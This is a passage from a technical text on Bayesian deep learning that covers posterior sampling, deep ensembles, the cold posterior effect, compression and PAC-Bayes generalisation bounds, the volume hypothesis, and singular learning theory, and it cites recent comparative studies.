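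Samplers for large networks also use the slope of the loss. Each step goes partly downhill and partly in a random direction, with enough noise to keep the walk from settling at the bottom. If we switch the noise off, one common sampler turns into SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. (Whether the randomness in ordinary SGD already amounts to posterior sampling is a separate question.)

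The guarantee applies to walks of unlimited length, but a real walk is finite and may never leave the region where it began. In *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that sampling is ready to replace the alternatives, but they concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation. They also stress that every prediction requires running every stored network, which can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running one.

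### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble, often of five or ten networks, needs no new algorithm. As a distribution over weights, it assigns equal probability to each network's weights and zero probability to all other weights.

Averaging networks can be justified without Bayesian reasoning. Suppose one network forecasts a 90% chance that a patient will be readmitted and another forecasts 50%. If the patient is readmitted, their log losses are 0.11 and 0.69, an average of 0.40, while the averaged forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.36. If the patient isn't readmitted, the average of their losses is 1.50 and the loss of the averaged forecast is 1.20. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, notes that this follows from the convexity of the loss. Whatever the outcome, the ensemble's loss can't exceed the average loss of its members.

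Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is also Bayesian. Wilson argues that it is an approximate posterior average. This average is an integral, and estimating it well requires only evaluations at the points that contribute most, not faithful samples from the posterior. Two nearly identical networks contribute little more than one, so a few good networks from different regions can improve the estimate more than a detailed description of a single region. On this view, ensembles have beaten some methods labeled Bayesian because they approximate the Bayesian average better, though they also take more compute to train.

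The objection is that the weights in the average don't come from Bayes' rule. Suppose the posterior has two equally high peaks, and one covers ten times the volume of the other. The posterior gives the broad peak a probability of 10/11. If half of all random starts lead to each peak, the ensemble gives each a weight of about one half, and adding members brings the broad peak's weight closer to one half, not to 10/11. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) lists other ways the approximation can fail, such as several starts ending at the same peak or at peaks with very different posterior densities. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* concludes that ensembles aren't Bayesian in the classical sense, but adds that ensemble methods designed to converge to the posterior don't predict better. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes a compromise that puts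 a local approximate posterior around each member.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, claim that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under empirical Bayes, in which the prior is chosen using the data. If any prior is allowed, the marginal likelihood is highest for priors that put all their probability on the parameter settings that best fit the data. Those settings all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. If every member of an ensemble has reached the highest possible likelihood, the ensemble is such a posterior.

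The mathematics is right, but the coin example shows that calling the procedure Bayesian then guarantees little. After three heads, the procedure selects a prior that gives probability 1 to a two-headed coin. This prior has a marginal likelihood of 1, compared with 1/4 for the uniform prior, and makes heads certain on the next toss. The proof also covers a single network that reaches the highest likelihood, so it can't explain why five networks are better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe the learned prior as particularly strong. It seems more informative to say that an ensemble averages as a Bayesian does, with weights that depend on the training process. Because of this dependence, disagreement among the networks can mislead, as Young's theorems showed.

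### What the comparisons found

Sommer and Rügamer collect recent results in which sampling did well.

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Compared with | Comparison result | Sampling result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Accuracy 0.90, log loss 0.30 | Accuracy 0.91, log loss 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Deep ensemble | Accuracy 0.77, log loss 0.99 | Accuracy 0.77, log loss 0.77 |
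| Wide image network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | One network with weights averaged over training | Log loss 0.56, calibration error 0.014 | Log loss 0.31, calibration error 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model, fine-tuning | 218 million of 8 billion | Ordinary SGD | Detection of unfamiliar inputs 0.80, language loss 4.20 | Detection 0.95, language loss 4.40 |

The detection score is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing.

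In the two comparisons with ensembles, sampling barely changed accuracy but improved the log loss, which also depends on how confident the network is when it is wrong. In the Llama experiment, sampling was much better at recognising unfamiliar inputs and somewhat worse at predicting English text. That experiment compared sampling with ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that sampling would beat an ensemble of fine-tuned models.

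Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training. On a small regression problem about aircraft wings, a single chain of 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 networks in less time. These results are encouraging but come from a position paper that picks examples that favour its position, and the first two rows of the table report earlier work by Sommer and colleagues. Sommer and Rügamer also recommend starting the chains from separately trained networks, so the best samplers are partly ensembles.

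Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Parametric Inference*, got a less favourable result for approximate posteriors. They studied amortised inference, in which a network trains on many simulated datasets so that it can immediately estimate the parameters for a new one. Some of their networks output a single best estimate and others a whole distribution. Across a benchmark of 88 tasks, the single estimates generally predicted better than the distributions, even though the assumed prior and likelihood were exactly right in the main tests, which should favour the posterior.

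In linear regression with 100 inputs, the exact posterior average had a squared error of 14.5, as did running several Markov chains separately on each dataset. Both kinds of amortised point estimate had an error of 28.1. The amortised posteriors ranged from 22.9 to 32.7, so some beat the point estimates, but none came near the exact average. In a task where a two-layer network had to sort inputs into five classes, the amortised posteriors all did worse than the amortised point estimates. They were right between 27% and 53% of the time, compared with about 61% for the point estimates and 64% for separate Markov chains.

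These results are evidence for averaging and against the shortcuts. Mittal and colleagues suggest that a network's many equivalent peaks are part of the problem, because a distribution has to represent them all, while a point estimate needs only one. They also tested the methods on 22 real datasets that didn't follow the simulated model, and no method was best on all of them.

Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that even large datasets typically leave epistemic uncertainty that matters. They measured this uncertainty as mutual information across different amounts of data, using ensembles, Markov chains and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and treats the resulting networks as samples. For image networks, the uncertainty usually fell as a power of the number of training examples. With an exponent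 of −0.5, for instance, halving the uncertainty would take four times the data. For a simple model like the coin, the exponent is −1.

The effect of model size on estimated uncertainty depended on the method. As ResNet image networks grew from 11.7 to 60.2 million weights, uncertainty increased under a variational method but showed no clear trend under dropout. In vision transformers, dropout gave slightly lower uncertainty for larger models. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 and applied a Laplace approximation, uncertainty stayed flat regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data, perhaps because the model had already been trained on so much text.

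Another test used a training method that prefers weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and the dropout estimate then rose with more data. That rise is hard to interpret as a real increase in uncertainty about photographs. The power laws may help predict the estimate a given method will produce on a larger dataset, but they don't show how much uncertainty remains after training without an exact posterior to compare against.

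### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Even a perfect approximation inherits the errors of the model. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.7, and starts with equal weight on each. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the posterior odds for 0.7 are

(0.7/0.2)^50 × (0.3/0.8)^50 = 1.3125^50,

or about 800,000 to 1.

Both hypotheses are false, and the learner is almost certain of one of them. The calculation is correct as a comparison, because on a fair coin the 0.7 hypothesis has an expected log loss of 0.78 per toss and the 0.2 hypothesis has 0.92, and this small difference adds up over 100 tosses. The learner cannot tell from the posterior that a fair-coin hypothesis, with an expected loss of 0.69, would have done better than both. The mutual information between the next toss and the hypothesis, which is the usual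 measure of the learner's ignorance, is almost zero.

More data makes the forecasts worse. Before the first toss, the learner averages 0.2 and 0.7 and forecasts heads at 45%, for an expected loss of 0.698. After 100 tosses, it forecasts heads at 70%, and the expected loss rises to 0.780.

Keeping a fixed weight of 40% on the first hypothesis and 60% on the second would give a forecast of exactly 50%. This is a combination of models, not a posterior average, though both are weighted sums. The posterior average assumes that one hypothesis produced all the tosses, and its weights express uncertainty about which one. With enough data, that uncertainty disappears and the average reduces to a single hypothesis. A combination treats the mixture itself as the rule, so its weights can stay at 40% and 60% however much data there is. Choosing the weights to minimise the log loss on these 100 tosses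 would give exactly that mixture.

A Bayesian can use the combination too, by treating each possible mixture as a hypothesis and putting a prior on the mixing weight. The posterior would then concentrate near 60%. A deep ensemble wouldn't help, because if each member is whichever of the two original hypotheses fits better, every member is 0.7. Wilson likewise notes that an ensemble of networks collapses if the posterior does. He adds that collapse is often desirable for a modern network, because its hypotheses are flexible enough to include a good one.

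### Cold posteriors

If the prior and likelihood are right, the exact posterior average gives the best forecasts on average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that, for two common kinds of network, the posterior average did worse than ordinary training, and a deliberately overconfident version did better than both.

They changed the posterior with a temperature T:

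tempered posterior(θ) ∝ [likelihood(θ) × prior(θ)]^(1/T).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 makes it "cold", which sharpens the peaks as if the learner had seen each record 1/T times. With a uniform prior, a temperature of 0.1 makes three heads count as thirty and raises the predicted probability of heads from 80% to 97%. As T approaches zero, only the highest peak remains. Cooling also narrows a Gaussian prior, whereas the method that Zhang and Randrianarisoa study gives extra weight only to the likelihood.

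Wenzel and colleagues sampled the weights of two networks, a small image network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and a text network that judged whether film reviews were positive. For the images, accuracy and log loss improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1 and stayed better than at T = 1 down to 0.0001. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that many successful Bayesian neural networks in the literature had used cold posteriors, in two cases because of an error in the code. They knew of no published network that worked well at T = 1.

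Faulty sampling was an obvious possible cause. The sampler was tested on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, so the model was correct by construction. It agreed with a more exact sampler, and both did best at T = 1. This made it more likely that the prior or the likelihood was wrong for real data, although a sampler that works on small networks may still fail on large ones.

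Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, review the explanations that followed. One concerns data augmentation, which means training on flipped, shifted or otherwise altered copies of each image. When Izmailov and colleagues repeated the experiments of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues explained that the usual way of including the copies undercounts the data, and cooling compensates by counting the data more heavily. This is strong evidence about the original image result, but augmentation doesn't fully explain the effect, because Nabarro and colleagues still found it after building augmentation into the model in a more principled way.

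Laurence Aitchison proposed that the labels are the cause. Benchmark datasets often include an image only if several people agree on its label. Suppose a network gives a 70% chance that any one person will label a picture a cat and a 30% chance that they will label it a dog. Three independent people will all say "cat" with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and all say "dog" with probability 3%. In the remaining 63% of cases they disagree, and the image never enters the dataset. The right likelihood for a cat label is then the cube of the network's probability, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/3 for the likelihood. If this explanation is right, the effect should appear on CIFAR-10 even without augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues found none there.

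A bad prior could also explain the cold posterior effect. Noci and colleagues found that the effect grew stronger as the dataset shrank, as we would expect if the prior were to blame, since a prior matters most when data are scarce. Marek and colleagues tried to repair the prior. They found that ResNet-20 at T = 1 had low confidence on its training images under Gaussian priors, whatever their width. They then built a prior that favours confident predictions on those images without favouring any particular label, and at T = 1 it nearly matched a cold posterior. This shows that a Bayesian can get most of the benefit of cooling from a prior belief that the labels contain little noise. That belief is reasonable for clean photographs, though Marek and colleagues arrived at their prior by trying to reproduce the effect of cooling.

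Several of these explanations involve underfitting, in which the posterior gives too much weight to networks that fit the training data poorly. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, proves that the cold posterior effect doesn't occur without underfitting, so a wrong model isn't enough to produce it. The fair coin example is consistent with this, because the learner is already too certain and cooling would make it more so. It needs a temperature of about 34, which would turn odds of 800,000 to 1 into 3 to 2 and bring the forecast back to 50%. Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for some other prior and likelihood, so tuning the temperature amounts to choosing among models.

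In 2026, Odgers and colleagues identified another reason that cooling can improve predictions, one that applies even when the prior and likelihood are correct and there is no augmentation. In their linear regressions, mean-field inference overstates the variance for familiar inputs, and cooling reduces it. In the example with two test results, a temperature of 0.52 gives exactly the right variance for patients like those in the records.

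In 2026, researchers still disagreed about how much of the cold posterior effect remained unexplained. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of it to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and call it a misconception that the effect reveals a flawed posterior. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference methods, and cites an argument that it depends on the network's architecture. The effect also appears outside image recognition. In *Priors Matter* (2025), programs learned simple video games by trial and error, and colder posteriors clearly did better across the five temperatures tested. The effect probably has more than one cause, and the original result no longer seems a good reason to think that exact Bayesian averaging fails for neural networks in general.

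Cooling can still be risky for anyone who needs the error bars. In the two-test example, the temperature that corrects the variance for familiar patients also shrinks it for the patient whose results are 1 and −1, from 11 times too small to 21 times too small. Odgers and colleagues find that a temperature above 1 works better for such unfamiliar inputs, but a hospital that tunes the temperature on held-out records from its usual patients would have no way to discover this.

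## Why networks with more weights than data generalise

Many of the networks in these experiments had more weights than training examples, yet they predicted new data well, whether researchers averaged over several networks or used just one. They should have overfitted badly, judging by the number of hypotheses they can express.

### Fitting random labels

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks reached zero training error, which they could only do by memorising the labels. The same kind of network, trained on the correct labels, predicted the labels of new photographs well. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points with d inputs each (recounted in Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000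 training images of 784 pixels, so such a network needs only 120,784 weights to fit any labelling of them.

The size of the function class alone cannot give a useful guarantee. The finite-class bound and similar bounds allow the same margin between training error and risk for every function in the class. They also hold for every source of data, including one that labels the digits at random. A network that fits 60,000 random labels has a training error of 0% and a risk of 90%, since a guess among ten digits is wrong nine times in ten. The margin must therefore be at least 90 percentage points, and the same margin applies when the labels are correct.

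Zhang and colleagues later proposed testing any measure meant to explain generalisation by checking whether its value differs between networks trained on real labels and networks trained on random ones.

### A prior that nobody has to believe

The finite-class bound divides the tolerated failure probability δ equally among the hypotheses. Suppose we instead give each hypothesis h a share P(h)δ, where the numbers P(h) add up to at most 1 and we fix them before seeing the data. The steps that gave the finite-class bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

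risk(h) ≤ empirical risk(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If all the shares are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H| and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. If they are unequal, the favoured hypotheses get narrower margins and the others get wider ones. The class can be infinite, as long as its hypotheses can be listed one after another.

P is a prior, but it doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that P need not include the true hypothesis or be used by the training method. A badly chosen P loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, so the guarantee is still frequentist.

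File size gives a convenient choice of P. If a hypothesis takes C bits to write down, we can set P(h) to about 2^(−C), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69C. (Marking where each file ends takes a few extra bits, which keep the values of P(h) from adding up to more than 1.) Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, compress it, and put its training error and file size into the formula.

Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of the 60,000 training digits and compresses to 10,000 bits, and δ is 0.05. Then ln(1/P(h)) is 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is 3. Their sum divided by 120,000 is 0.058, and the square root of that is 0.24, so the error on new digits is at most 26%. A million uncompressed weights at 32 bits each take up 32 million bits, which gives a bound of about 1,360%. This is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The bound is better than guessing only if the file is smaller than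 about 134,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes.

The bound passes Zhang and colleagues' test. There are 10^60,000 ways to label 60,000 images with ten digits, and files shorter than about 199,000 bits can describe only a tiny fraction of them. A network that fits random labels will therefore almost certainly need a longer file, which makes its margin at least 107 points. The bound then gives no guarantee, as it should, because no network can predict random labels well.

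A bound of 26% is still far above the training error, but some published bounds are tighter. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights, and reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds for language models with billions of weights.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Writing down a weight to 32 bits is wasteful if small changes to it hardly affect the predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this waste. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard that Valiant introduced.) They apply to a learner that draws fresh weights from a distribution Q for every prediction. Q can depend on the data in any way, while P must again be fixed beforehand. In one common version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

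average risk ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where both averages are over Q and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to P.

For a single weight, let P be a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1. Suppose training sets the weight to 0.8, and the predictions hardly change if it moves by 0.1. We can then let Q be a bell curve centred on 0.8 with standard deviation 0.1. Its divergence from P is 2.1, or about 3 bits instead of 32. If a weight has no effect on the predictions, its Q can equal P, which adds nothing to the divergence, so a network can have many such weights without weakening its guarantee.

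This is one reason to expect good predictions from "flat" solutions, where the loss barely rises when the weights change slightly. Wilson cautions that the usual measure of flatness depends on how we parameterise the model, as the MAP estimate does, and that we can easily construct flatter solutions that predict no better.

Q doesn't have to be a Bayesian posterior. But with log loss, variational inference also trades training loss against the divergence from Q to P, and the best Q is the posterior. A Bayesian and a PAC-Bayesian can therefore do the same calculation, but the Bayesian's forecasts are only as credible as the prior P, while the PAC-Bayesian only needs to have chosen P before looking at the data.

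### A polynomial with 151 weights

Wilson argues that none of this behaviour is peculiar to neural networks, and that it seems mysterious only to people who equate a model's complexity with its number of parameters. The main example is a polynomial whose coefficients are penalised more heavily for higher powers of x.

Suppose the only record is y = 1 at x = 1, and the model is a polynomial of degree 15. The polynomial fits this record if its 16 coefficients add up to 1. If we penalise the squares of the coefficients equally, each coefficient is 1/16, and the prediction at x = 2 is about 4,096. If the penalty is instead ten times larger for each successive power, the coefficients are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, and the prediction at x = 2 is 1.125. Raising the degree to 150 leaves that prediction at 1.125, but the prediction under the equal penalty grows to a number with 44 digits.

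Wilson fitted a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty of this kind. The fitted curves were simple for simple data and more complicated for complicated data, and the polynomial could also fit pure noise exactly. In another test, a penalised degree-15 polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, on three problems and at every sample size. Wilson calls the preference created by such a penalty a soft inductive bias, because it favours some hypotheses without excluding any.

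A Gaussian process behaves similarly. When Wilson and Izmailov altered some of the CIFAR-10 labels, it fitted all of them and still predicted reasonably well. As they altered more labels, its predictions became steadily worse and its marginal likelihood fell.

Wilson gives a similar explanation for double descent, in which the test error falls as a model grows, then rises, then falls again. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit the training data, because a model of that size has few ways to fit them. A larger model can fit them in many ways, some of them simpler, and training may find one of those. Wilson reproduces the pattern with a linear model and traces its discovery to 1989 or earlier.

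The polynomial shows that a large number of weights is no reason to expect overfitting. But its preference for simple curves comes from a penalty that someone chose deliberately, and nobody designs such a preference into an ordinary network. The file-size bound explains why a compressible network that fits its data will predict well, but not why training finds compressible networks. If trained networks had needed ten-megabyte files, the theorem would still have been true, but its bounds would have been useless.

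After training, a large network can often be compressed into a smaller file than a small network can. Wilson calls the reason for this an open question. One suggestion is that adding weights greatly increases the share of weight space taken up by simple solutions, so nearly any method that reaches a low loss would end up at one of them.

### Random networks and simple functions

Untrained networks favour simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such strings. They drew random weights 100 million times, noted which function each network computed, and measured its complexity by how far a compression algorithm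 could shorten the string.

The probability that a random network computed a particular function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. The number of functions rises roughly exponentially with complexity, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and random networks computed simple and complex functions about equally often. By contrast, a function picked uniformly at random from all possible functions would almost certainly be complex.

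Mingard and colleagues then tested whether networks predict worse when their preference for simple functions is weakened. They weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve, which makes complex functions more common in one type of network. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. Networks with the usual starting weights did well when the true function was simple. Networks whose starting weights were eight times as spread out did much worse, and every method failed when the true function was very complex.

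This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the preference changed the predictions. But the spread of the starting weights also affects how SGD proceeds, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the preference from the effect of SGD.

If random networks favour simple functions, we could in principle learn without SGD by drawing random weights until a network fits every training example. This procedure, known as guess-and-check, samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the distribution of starting weights and whose likelihood is 1 for networks that fit every example and 0 for the rest. It also has a guarantee like the prior-weighted bound. If a random network computes the true function with probability p, guess-and-check stops after about 1/p tries on average. It has then effectively chosen from about 1/p hypotheses, so ln(1/p) replaces ln|H|.

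In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well take up far more space than those that predict badly. This is called the volume hypothesis. If it is right, SGD needs no bias towards good solutions, since most of the solutions it could find are good.

### Trained networks compared with random ones

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with an approximate posterior. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times, from different random starts, to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, which allow about 10^30 possible sets of answers. They also drew a million samples from the approximate posterior.

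The same few tens of answer sets made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probabilities of a given answer set usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler, and that differences between training methods are a second-order effect.

The agreement is striking, but the posterior came from a Gaussian process, which matches a network exactly only when the network's layers are infinitely wide. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the result therefore doesn't apply to practical networks. They ran guess-and-check itself on ordinary networks.

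With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, networks found by guess-and-check, which draws weights at random until they fit the training images, averaged 82.8% accuracy on new digits. SGD reached 83.6% from the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, and 96.3% from standard ones. Chiang and colleagues' starting weights were so large that SGD practically stopped once a network classified the training images correctly, because its loss was already close to zero. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which digit these networks choose.

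Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted every training image, but SGD nearly always made them more accurate on new ones. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but about the same when found by guess-and-check, so the benefit of width comes from the training method. Deeper networks generalised worse with guess-and-check and the same or worse with SGD, so the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

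Peleg and Hein's evidence against the volume hypothesis is strong for tiny datasets, but they tested no more than 32 images. Guess-and-check is impractical for much larger datasets because each additional yes-or-no label roughly doubles the number of random guesses needed.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) could use 600 images and all ten digits because they counted networks instead of guessing weights at random until a network fit the training images. Each weight was +1 or −1, so even the smallest network, with 75,958 weights, had 2^75,958 possible versions. Their algorithm repeatedly flips a few weights and checks the new network's accuracy on the training and test images. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each pair of accuracies, and is less likely to move to pairs it estimates to be common. Eventually it spends about equal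 time on all the pairs in its range, and the estimates then show how common each one is.

The table gives the results for the smallest network on MNIST. For random networks, it gives the most common test accuracy among those with no training errors. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training images at every step.

| Training images | Random networks | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
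| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap between random networks and full-batch gradient descent fell from 30.2 points to 13.5, and the gap between random networks and SGD from 27.4 to 6.7. Results were broadly similar for two other architectures and a set of clothing images, although the gap widened again for the deeper network on MNIST between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues think the narrowing gap reconciles Peleg and Hein's findings with a study by Yang and colleagues, which used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often predicted at least as well as trained ones.

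The gap shrinks partly because two accuracies must come closer together as both approach 100%. Random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by that measure gradient descent's advantage on MNIST grew. Measured against SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The random choice of training examples at each step doesn't seem to be what helps either, because full-batch gradient descent had a higher average accuracy than SGD in all nine MNIST comparisons.

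This result and the Gaussian-process comparison suggest that, with enough data, typical networks that fit the training data also predict well. Neither shows that SGD samples from the posterior of a large modern network. Pakman and colleagues used small networks with unusual weights, and they present these networks as a way to study effects that are otherwise hard to observe.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of the volume hypothesis. The strongest is that training draws a network from the Bayesian posterior. They consider this "likely false" for real networks. In a weaker version, the chance that training ends in a region of low loss is proportional to the region's volume, even if SGD doesn't explore each region as a Bayesian sampler would.

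Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around a trained network by moving away from it in random directions until its predictions changed noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, they estimated that the probability of drawing such a network at random was 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, which is more than it takes to store the weights uncompressed, so it would not help in a file-size bound. The method tends to underestimate volumes, and they say it is unclear how close their figures are to the true values.

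Comparisons between networks may be more informative. In one experiment, two image networks were trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with an extra objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the network with the extra objective predicted new images worse, and by the end of training it occupied a smaller region of weight space. The volume hypothesis predicts this result, but the experiment didn't measure how often SGD reaches regions of different sizes.

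### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes more exactly how volume affects prediction for learners that average over the posterior. It applies when different weight settings can compute the same function, as they can in neural networks.

Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, predicts y as abx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where the average of x² is 1 and x in fact has no effect on y. The expected log loss then exceeds its minimum by a²b²/2. This excess is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the weights that minimise the loss form a cross in the (a, b) plane. In the ordinary linear model y = ax₁ + bx₂, with independent inputs of the same size, the excess is (a² + b²)/2, which is zero only at a = b = 0.

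Let the prior for each weight be uniform from −1 to 1. The table shows how much of the prior falls on nearly perfect settings.

| Excess log loss below | Share of settings, y = abx | Share of settings, y = ax₁ + bx₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.00005 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.0000005 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

In the linear model, making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the share 100 times smaller. In the product model, it makes the share only about six or seven times smaller, and this factor slowly approaches 10, the square root of 100, as the tolerance shrinks. In general, for a small tolerance ε, the share is roughly proportional to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of ln(1/ε). The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1 for the linear model and 1/2 for the product model. The exact share in the product model is t(1 + ln(1/t)), with t = √(2ε).

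Watanabe proved that the posterior predictive's expected excess log loss on new data is approximately λ/n after n records. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so the loss is about d/(2n). The product model has two weights but the same λ as an ordinary model with one. After 1,000 records, its leading term is 0.0005, compared with 0.001 for the linear model. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) also gives the next term, which comes from the logarithm in the volume formula and lowers the product model's figure by 0.00014.

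λ is only 1/2 in this model because the predictions depend only on the product ab, so the data have just one number to determine. It would still be 1/2 if the true product were 0.5. In other models, λ depends on the true relationship. One example is y = a × tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve common in networks. If the true a and b aren't zero, λ is 1 because the data can determine both (apart from a change of sign in both). If x has no effect, λ is 1/2. The second weight therefore adds its full share to a Bayesian learner's error only when the true relationship uses it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) states the general rule that λ is never more than d/2, and concludes that the Bayesian error depends on the source of the data as well as on the number of parameters.

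The learning coefficient λ also affects how posterior probability is divided between regions of similar solutions. A region's negative log marginal likelihood is roughly the total log loss of its best setting plus λ ln n, where n is the number of records. Suppose one region has λ = 10, and another has λ = 20 but a log loss 0.01 lower per record. The second region gains 0.01n from its better fit and loses 10 ln n for its complexity. Ignoring smaller terms, the first region has more posterior probability up to about 9,100 records, and the second has more after that. If both fit perfectly, the first region's advantage keeps growing with n.

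*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that λ ln n is a description length, so it plays much the same role as ln(1/P(h)) in the file-size bound. With 60,000 records, the 10,000-bit digit network corresponds to a λ of about 630. A network with a million weights that all mattered separately would have a λ of 500,000.

Watanabe's results apply in the limit where the number of records grows while the model stays the same, and a network with more weights than records may be far from that limit. The theory assumes the exact posterior, and its standard version also assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly.

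### From the posterior to SGD

Gradient descent selects among perfect solutions differently from the posterior, even in the product model. With very small steps, it keeps a² − b² constant, so from a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 it ends at a = 0.49 and b = 0. From almost any other start, it also ends on an arm of the cross. The posterior instead gradually gathers around the centre as records accumulate, because nearly perfect settings are most plentiful there. The difference is harmless here because every point on the cross makes the same predictions. In a large network, perfect solutions can make different predictions for new inputs, so the choice matters.

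According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is therefore little reason in advance to expect methods such as SGD to tend towards the solutions to which the posterior gives more probability. The paper does mention proofs that SGD converges to such solutions in some special models whose outputs depend on the squares of the weights.

Others argue that the noise in SGD makes it sample from a posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD samples a tempered posterior in the long run, at a temperature that rises with step size and falls with batch size. The steps and batches must be small, and the noise must vary little across weight settings. Scherlis and Belrose reply that in practice the noise is stronger in directions where the loss is steep, which is enough to stop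 SGD from sampling that posterior. Adding artificial noise of equal strength in every direction fixes this in principle, but training would take unrealistically long.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as a slow spread through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. The long-run distribution they derive is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on the local learning coefficient. They tested this by training many copies of a small network on artificial data and sorting the solutions into clusters. SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than the posterior predicted, and their correction removed nearly all of the difference. They chose one constant in the correction to fit the SGD results best, so the close match is weaker evidence than it appears. Their theory also assumes that SGD settles into a steady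 state, and it doesn't cover Adam, a widely used variant.

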